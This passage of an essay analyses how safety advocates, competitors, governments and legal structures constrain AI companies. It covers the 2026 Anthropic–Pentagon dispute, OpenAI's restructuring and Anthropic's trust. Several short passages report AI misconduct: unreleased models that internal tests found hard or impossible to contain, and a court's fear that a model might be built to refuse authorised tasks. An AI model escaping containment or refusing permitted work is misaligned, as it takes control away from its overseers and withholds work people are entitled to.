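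The federal bill would cover someone in Coxon's job, but only if he took his concerns to an agency, Congress or someone responsible inside the company. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff waive these rights, including by forcing disputes into private arbitration. Like SB 53, it would not protect messages to outside evaluators.

European law gives the most protection to people who go public. It covers those who do so after the authorities fail to act on a report, or when they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But it operates through each member state's law, so it probably does little for someone employed in San Francisco, or in London, where DeepMind is based.

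Legislators could close part of this gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of people whom staff may tell. The rule could cover only evaluators the company has engaged, and only information relevant to their assessment. That would protect someone in Korbak's position. Companies would reasonably object to a broader rule that let employees send secrets to any group that called itself an evaluator.

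## Competitors and governments: pressure on the owner from outside

An owner can agree with its safety advocates and still turn them down, because most safeguards take time or money and a rival that does without them may win its customers and overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and gave competition as a main reason. The same month, the Pentagon threatened to punish the company for keeping two limits on military use.

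### The two-company safeguard game

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before every release. The payoffs below cover everything the owners care about, including safety. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
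| **A drops it** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If owner B keeps the safeguard, owner A gets 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 3 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 3, when each would have got 6 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both owners care about safety.

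Advocates can change A's choice by lowering its payoff from dropping the safeguard. A will keep the safeguard whatever B does if resignations would lower that payoff by more than 2, or if A's owner values keeping its word at more than 2. But if B then drops the safeguard, A gets 1 and B gets 8, so the advocates have weakened the careful company and strengthened the careless one. An owner who foresees this will resist them harder than the burden of the safeguard alone would suggest.

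Now suppose each company can sign an enforceable agreement to keep the safeguard, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **A does not sign** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Signing can't hurt A. If B signs too, A gets 6 instead of 3, and if B refuses, A can drop the safeguard and still get 3. So an owner who would be foolish to accept the safeguard alone can accept it on the condition that B does too, without caring any more about safety. Advocates can also use such an offer to test an owner who blames the competition, because an owner who refuses even the conditional version must have another reason.

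The agreement works only if each company expects the other to obey it. Let q be the chance that B signs and then secretly drops the safeguard. Signing is worth 6 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 6 − 5q to A, which is more than 3 only if q is below 60 percent. A third company that refuses to sign causes a similar problem, because it can take customers from both A and B.

### Negotiating with two sides at once

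In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiations in which each negotiator must satisfy both the other party and their own side as two-level games. For example, a president negotiating a treaty must reach terms with another country and then get the legislature at home to approve them. A legislature that is hard to please makes the talks more likely to fail, but it can also get its country better terms, because the president can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything less.

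The chief executive of an AI company is in a similar position if top researchers might resign over a contract. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike with the Trump administration, or with each other, will also have to satisfy their leading scientists.

Suppose we score a military contract from 0, for no limits on use, to 100, for every limit the researchers want. If the Pentagon will accept any score up to 60, the chief executive will accept any score from 20 up, and they settle halfway between those limits, the contract scores 40.

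| Most the Pentagon will accept | Least the company will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 (chief executive decides alone) | 40 |
| 60 | 50 (researchers would reject less) | 55 |
| 30 (a rival offers looser terms) | 20 (chief executive decides alone) | 25 |
| 30 (a rival offers looser terms) | 50 (researchers would reject less) | No deal |

With no rival, the researchers' resistance raises the result from 40 to 55. Once a rival has offered the Pentagon looser terms, the same resistance leaves the company without a contract, and the military uses the rival's model. For resistance to help, the Pentagon also has to believe that the researchers would object. A chief executive has good reason to exaggerate their anger, so public dissent can be useful even to an executive who finds it annoying, because it shows the Pentagon that the anger is real.

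### Leaving to found a rival

Some advocates have responded to an owner's refusal by starting a competitor. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 largely to keep Google, which had bought DeepMind, from controlling advanced AI. Altman had written to Musk that May that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Five years later, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough.

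Each of these exits added another company that has to compete for money, chips and customers. Suppose each company independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping a safeguard. If there are three companies instead of one, the chance that all of them keep it falls from 80 percent to about 51 percent (0.8³), while the chance that at least one does rises to more than 99 percent. The chance that all of them keep it matters more if a single careless company could cause a catastrophe, but one careful company may be enough to show lawmakers and customers that the safeguard is practical.

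There is some historical evidence for both readings. Google rushed to respond to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and merged its two AI laboratories five months later. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race, but this achieved little because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI probably also weakened the safety advocates who stayed. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, some of the people most likely to have supported them had been working for a competitor for almost three years.

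Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar safety frameworks. Frustrated employees might not have won such policies by staying at a larger company. Nobody can say how quickly AI would have advanced without the departures that created OpenAI and Anthropic. The case that these departures sped up the race seems stronger for OpenAI, which helped to start the commercial contest, than for Anthropic, which joined it later. The best evidence that Anthropic's founders created a company able to stick to its limits under pressure is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

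### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) later set out the undisputed facts of that dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

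In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract include similar language. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

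Hegseth's claim about other suppliers was believable. Common Dreams cited a New York Times report that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. But Claude had been the first AI model the military could use on classified data, so replacing it would take work.

Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) based the surveillance limit on the same worry about purchased personal data that critics later raised over Google's contract. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might prove vital to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on the problem. He also said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. According to Fortune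 (2026), Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation, gave the military six months to switch to other suppliers, and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating by email, sent Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

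Putnam's theory may help explain why they never closed that gap, since each side had reduced the number of deals it could accept. After the president publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military, any Pentagon official who accepted Anthropic's limits would have seemed to be giving in. Anthropic had made it equally hard for itself to retreat by publishing its refusal.

### OpenAI's contract

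OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

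The published wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is weaker than that description suggests. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon could therefore allow more by changing its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for one directive on testing weapons, but the clause on human control has no date.

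OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs the safety filters itself, and involves staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI has a chance of noticing a forbidden use. Anthropic had firmer limits but no way to check whether they were followed. Neither company got the ideal contract for an advocate, which would combine Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's access.

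After the backlash from staff and customers, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract on 2 March. The new text prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Putnam would expect a negotiator to benefit from opposition at home in this way. The Pentagon had just broken with one supplier and had reason to keep the next one happy. The surveillance limit still covers only intentional use "consistent with applicable laws", so lawyers could argue over how much it adds. But OpenAI's critics got more in three days than Google's would get after months of petitions.

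OpenAI's agreement also gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise with Anthropic. If both companies really shared the same limits, they might have done better by refusing together, with each promising to hold out only if the other did. The Pentagon would still have had xAI, but a much worse choice of models. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the conflict and open a path for its competitors, which may be true, but the agreement weakened Anthropic's bargaining position regardless.

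### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

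On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its earlier argument that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

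Supporters of the Pentagon thought she had missed the practical problem. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't supply a critical military system and also reserve control over lawful uses of it. Michael had testified that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. A commander could reasonably worry about having to phone a software company during an operation. That worry is a good reason to buy from another company, but a poor reason to bar contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

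The Washington court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. This fear is harder to disprove than the fear that Anthropic would tamper with a model already in use, because it concerns models Anthropic has yet to build. The decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands.

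By then the military was already leaving Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon had almost finished moving its classified work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

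### When the owner takes the advocates' side

At Google, Alex Turner needed Jeff Dean to persuade Sundar Pichai to turn down a contract. At Anthropic, Amodei was negotiating with the Pentagon himself and already held the advocates' position, so nobody had to organise a petition or threaten to resign, and the Pentagon couldn't hope that executives would quietly overrule their staff. Amodei could also refuse by doing nothing, because the limits were in the existing contract and the Pentagon needed his consent to remove them. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, needed Google's consent to change anything.

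An executive who believes in the limits loses one of the advantages Putnam describes, because he can't plausibly claim that only his researchers are stopping him from signing. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers also complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash.

The refusal put far more at risk than the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about their concerns over the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic survived and was worth more than $1 trillion by November, but the early court order in California had limited the damage. A smaller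 company, or one without a model the government still wanted, might have had to give in.

Publicity probably hurt Anthropic too. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company mainly for criticising it in public, and she thought it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a deal once they had made an example of Anthropic. Going public did win the company allies, as advocates usually hope it will, including employees of OpenAI and Google who filed a brief on its behalf, but a government can retaliate in ways that an employer can't.

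Anthropic got only part of what it asked for. It never removed the two limits from its own contracts, so it kept its promise where Google had not. But the military could still use AI for the purposes Anthropic opposed, because the Pentagon bought other models on looser terms. To prevent that, Anthropic needed its competitors to refuse as well.

### Pacing the Frontier

In late July 2026, employees across the industry petitioned for something closer to a conditional agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of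 automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to pause yet.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers of the request on 28 July, and the number soon reached 1,171. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

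Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese article published the next day, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI said the world might eventually have to control the speed of AI development, and hoped to join other laboratories and open-source developers in an effort led by the American government. Google had made no statement on its official account by then. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected that predictions of doom and plans for centralised control were more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the petition.

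Owners and advocates signed the same petition because it asked for a rule that would cover everyone. An executive who would reject a pause at one company can support tools for pacing all of them, just as company A can sign the conditional agreement in the game. The petition was also easy for companies to support because it committed them to nothing. Some critics suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules to suit themselves. A better test of the companies' support will come if the tools are built and a company has to decide whether to accept a limit that would noticeably restrict it.

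### Staff doubts in November

Four months later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models their companies had already built. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), Mills reported in November that these unreleased models were hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain even in internal tests. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal, stop training, or sell narrower products to a limited group.

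Both companies answered that they might slow down. Anthropic said it might do so even at a disadvantage, which goes further than its February policy, which promised only to consider a delay if the company was ahead of its rivals. But a spokesperson's statement doesn't bind the company, and both companies kept the decision for themselves.

The same dispute is taking place inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers at the two companies could act together. Those at OpenAI could offer to refuse certain training work if those at Anthropic did the same, which would weaken each company's argument that the other would overtake it. There is no public sign that they have tried.

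### When antitrust law or mistrust gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict supply. A good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. AI companies that jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon would have a different aim, but their lawyers would worry about that case.

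Antitrust law still lets each company decide independently to delay a model. Competitors can also jointly ask the government for a rule. Courts generally protect such requests even when the rule would reduce competition, so *Pacing the Frontier* carried little antitrust risk. Companies can usually share safety research and develop testing standards too, as long as they don't use them to fix prices or exclude rivals. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement to slow down, but it is a poor reason for refusing to support a slowdown required by the government.

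Mistrust can block an agreement even when it is legal. On the day OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in its deal were "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The memo leaked within a week. OpenAI meanwhile said publicly that its contract had better safeguards than Anthropic's. Two companies that describe each other's promises this way are unlikely to think the chance of cheating is well below 60 percent.

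Outsiders can test a released model and see roughly how capable it is, so a company would struggle to hide that it had broken an agreement about releases. It could hide a training run much more easily. If staff persuade two competing companies to keep their strongest models internal, each will know less about what the other has built, and an agreement to stop training will be harder to trust.

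## Promises that someone else can enforce

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would hesitate to rely on each other's promises because nobody could punish a breach. Safety advocates have the same problem with the owner of their own company. No one but the company itself could enforce Google's AI Principles or OpenAI's computing pledge. A few other arrangements give an outsider some power over an AI company, though what the outsider can do varies widely.

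### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller will accept anything above $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller knows the buyer won't pay that and has to settle for about $16,000.

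The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it. If the two parties to a promise can change it by agreement, it binds the one who made it only while the other has a reason to refuse. Suppose the buyer and the third person can agree to cancel the bet, and the seller holds out for $18,000. If the buyer walks away, neither he nor the third person gains anything. If he pays the third person $500 to cancel the bet and then buys the house, he still gains $1,500. Both prefer this, so a seller who expects it will ignore the bet.

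Owners can benefit from being bound too. In the earlier example of advocates whose power was about to fade, both sides would have been better off if the owner could have made a binding promise to give the advocates a permanent share. Schelling pointed out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued. This right helps companies borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

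### When breaking a promise pays

Let G be what the owner gains by breaking a promise, F the penalty if someone enforces it, and q the chance that someone does. An owner who cares only about money breaks the promise if

G > q × F.

Suppose an owner would gain $2 billion by breaking a promise, and the penalty is $5 billion. If the chance of enforcement is 30 percent, the expected penalty is only $1.5 billion, so the owner breaks the promise. Above 40 percent, the expected penalty is larger than the gain, so the owner keeps it.

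| Situation | Chance of enforcement | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 30% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Break |
| Penalty only | 50% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Keep |
| Penalty arrives three years late | 50% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | Break |
| Court also cancels the gain | 30% | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion | Keep |

In the third row, the owner is assumed to discount the future by 10 percent a year, so a penalty three years away counts for over a quarter less than the same penalty today. In the last row, a court that enforces the promise also takes back the $2 billion. An order that stops or reverses a breach can therefore be more effective than a large fine imposed late.

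Enforcement succeeds only if someone discovers the breach, someone with a legal right to act does so, and that person wins in time. If the chances of these are 80, 75 and 80 percent, the chance of enforcement is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 48 percent, and the owner keeps its promise. If the chance of discovery falls to 60 percent, the chance of enforcement falls to 36 percent and the owner breaks the promise. If nobody has the right to act, the chance of enforcement is zero, even if everyone knows about the breach.

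### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which gave public officials power over it that they don't have over Google or Anthropic. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept full control. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would have owned shares in the new company and funded charitable work, but it would have lost control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this plan with the earlier structure and the one OpenAI completed in October 2025.

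| | From 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two at best | Mission alone counts on safety and security |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
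| State oversight | Over the nonprofit, and so over the business | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 conditions |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, so its view that the result was a substantial improvement on the proposal is more credible. It still considered the result worse than the 2019 structure.

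The financial terms could also affect safety. The nonprofit gets extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

### How outsiders gained leverage

Former employees had no vote on the restructuring, but the law gave two public officials a say. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervises charitable assets in that state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and her office worked with Bonta's.

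Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise Not For Private Gain's public letters urging both attorneys general to stop the plan. A wider coalition of outside groups also campaigned against it. The campaigners could supply arguments and publicity, while the attorneys general could go to court. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control.

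Delay also helped the attorneys general. OpenAI had told investors it would restructure, and some of their funding depended on the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the investment company SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the deal was close. The attorneys general lost nothing by waiting another month, so they were the patient side in Rubinstein's terms.

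OpenAI's best outside option was to leave California. According to Obsolete, executives told the Wall Street Journal that they might leave, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if California sued. Moving the headquarters would not have removed Delaware's authority.

Microsoft could also block the restructuring. It agreed to it in return for a stake of about 27 percent, worth $135 billion, and new partnership terms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft used its veto to get money and rights to technology, while the attorneys general used theirs mainly to get rules.

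Obsolete argues that the attorneys general settled for too little. Legal experts had told Obsolete that OpenAI should have to prove the change would advance its mission, and the attorneys general had the power to block the deal. OpenAI kept most of what it wanted, including an end to the profit caps. But a court fight could have lasted years, and the attorneys general might have lost it and ended up with no conditions.

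### What the conditions require

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware's are nearly the same. Four of them matter most for safety:

- **Decisions on safety and security.** The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money. The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's stated mission, and either attorney general can act if the directors ignore the rule.
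- **Power to halt releases.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee uses this power itself. If it neglects its duty, the attorneys general can intervene.
- **The nonprofit's special shares.** Its Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit can enforce that right as a shareholder, and the attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to use it for the mission.
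- **Notice of major changes.** The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N shares or a move out of the state. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

OpenAI has some room to avoid each condition. Executives could describe a launch decision as commercial rather than a matter of safety. An unpublished document from September 2024 defines part of the committee's authority, so outsiders can't check its exact limits. The mission-only rule does not clearly cover lobbying, although laws may affect safety more than any one release does.

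The notice condition gives California time to object but no automatic veto. The 21-day period doesn't start if the notice is missing information, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If the state still objects to the plan, it has to persuade a judge to block it.

The most serious weakness is that the nonprofit and the company have nearly the same board members. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board. The conditions required a second such director within a year. The committee's right to approve safety decisions rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and mostly the same people act for both sides, which makes the contract very close to Schelling's cancellable bet. California therefore requires advance notice of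 any material change to the committee's authority.

Shareholders can also weaken the nonprofit's control. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit would choose the replacements, but directors who wanted to keep their seats would have a reason to avoid angering investors.

Just after the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism is fair, but the old nonprofit board had at least tried when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Unhappy employees can also appeal to the committee. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, asked the committee and two other internal bodies to oppose developments that would make models harder to monitor. The committee can do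 that for any model OpenAI wants to release.

California's memorandum ends only if both the state and OpenAI agree, so they can also agree to rewrite it. If OpenAI's structure lowers the price of its shares in a stock market listing, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general to ask for changes (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Whether the conditions hold would then depend on who is in those offices at the time.

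### Musk's lawsuit and the deadline

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit was a private attempt to enforce OpenAI's original promise to remain a nonprofit. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The law gave him three years to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether Musk had met the deadline depended on facts the jury had already weighed.

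The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise, but it showed how an owner can benefit from gradual change. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took several rounds of investment from Microsoft, and only later proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A supporter who sues at the first small step looks unreasonable and may lose, but if they wait for an unmistakable breach, the deadline to sue may pass during the smaller steps.

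Specific conditions reduce this problem. If OpenAI moved its headquarters without notice, everyone would know which promise it had broken and when. It is much harder to tell when a company stopped putting its mission first.

Musk's motives also weakened him as a defender of the public, because his company xAI would have gained if a court had disrupted its rival. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a public official without a competing company would have been a more convincing plaintiff.

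### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic did not start under a charity, so its founders designed their own outside check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

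The trust can act whenever its members think the directors are neglecting the mission, but its main tool, replacing directors, is too slow to stop a dangerous release next week unless the new directors are ready to step in at once. Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's, who are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI.

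No attorney general oversees Anthropic as a charity. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue if the company neglects its public benefit. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the trustees, and others can overrule them.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) lists three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of them. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time because Anthropic expected the need for commitment to increase with the power of its technology. Raising the requirement was a good idea, since most promises to safety advocates weaken as AI becomes more valuable. But the public has never seen the full trust agreement, as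 loops notes, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority must be.

Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes the trust workable. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for some things but back off before they provoke a revolt. The trust's bargaining power depends on how much getting rid of it would hurt others. If dismantling the trust would cost Anthropic $10 billion in lost goodwill and legal trouble, the trustees can insist on a safeguard that costs $3 billion but probably not one that costs $50 billion. The switch therefore leaves the trust weakest in the most expensive disputes, which may well be the most important.

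The share listing in November 2026 changed who can influence that switch. A single Class F share gives the founders a majority of the general votes, while employees received Class E stock that votes only on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to take over once enough founders leave.

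If he is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trustees without the founders, which protects the trust from stock-market investors who want quick returns. But the arrangement gives the trust less power over Dario Amodei and the other founders, whom it might one day need to restrain. The founders would also need employees' support to overrule the trust, so safety advocates on the staff could defend it by voting no. Those advocates are now a smaller part of the company, however. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, and most employees own shares that a costly safeguard might make less valuable.

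### Ben & Jerry's after the sale

OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's trust are too new to show whether an independent body can last for decades inside a for-profit company. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a longer test, with much lower stakes. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had combined business with progressive politics since 1978. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to put an independent board in charge of the social mission.

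*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the eleven-member board of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever chose two members. Under the contract, the other nine were independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. DeepMind's 3-3-3 proposal had left open who would choose the independent directors. The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had primary responsibility for the social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that damaged its integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

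For about twenty years the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan, an expensive concession that the board won without going to court.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when the board announced that sales in Israeli-occupied territory would end. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee that his licence would not continue after 2022. Unilever had objected, but it soon faced boycotts, and several American states sold its securities. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Ben & Jerry's probably caused only part of that fall, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer health business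 that winter.

In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories. In 2025 it moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Greenfield resigned the same year in protest at how the parent company was treating the brand. That December Ben & Jerry's removed Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, and set new limits on how long directors could serve. Most of the other independent directors have also left.

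The directors had sued, and on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his view that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over how directors are appointed and removed. They could still challenge the new rules on who may serve and pursue some missed payments for themselves.

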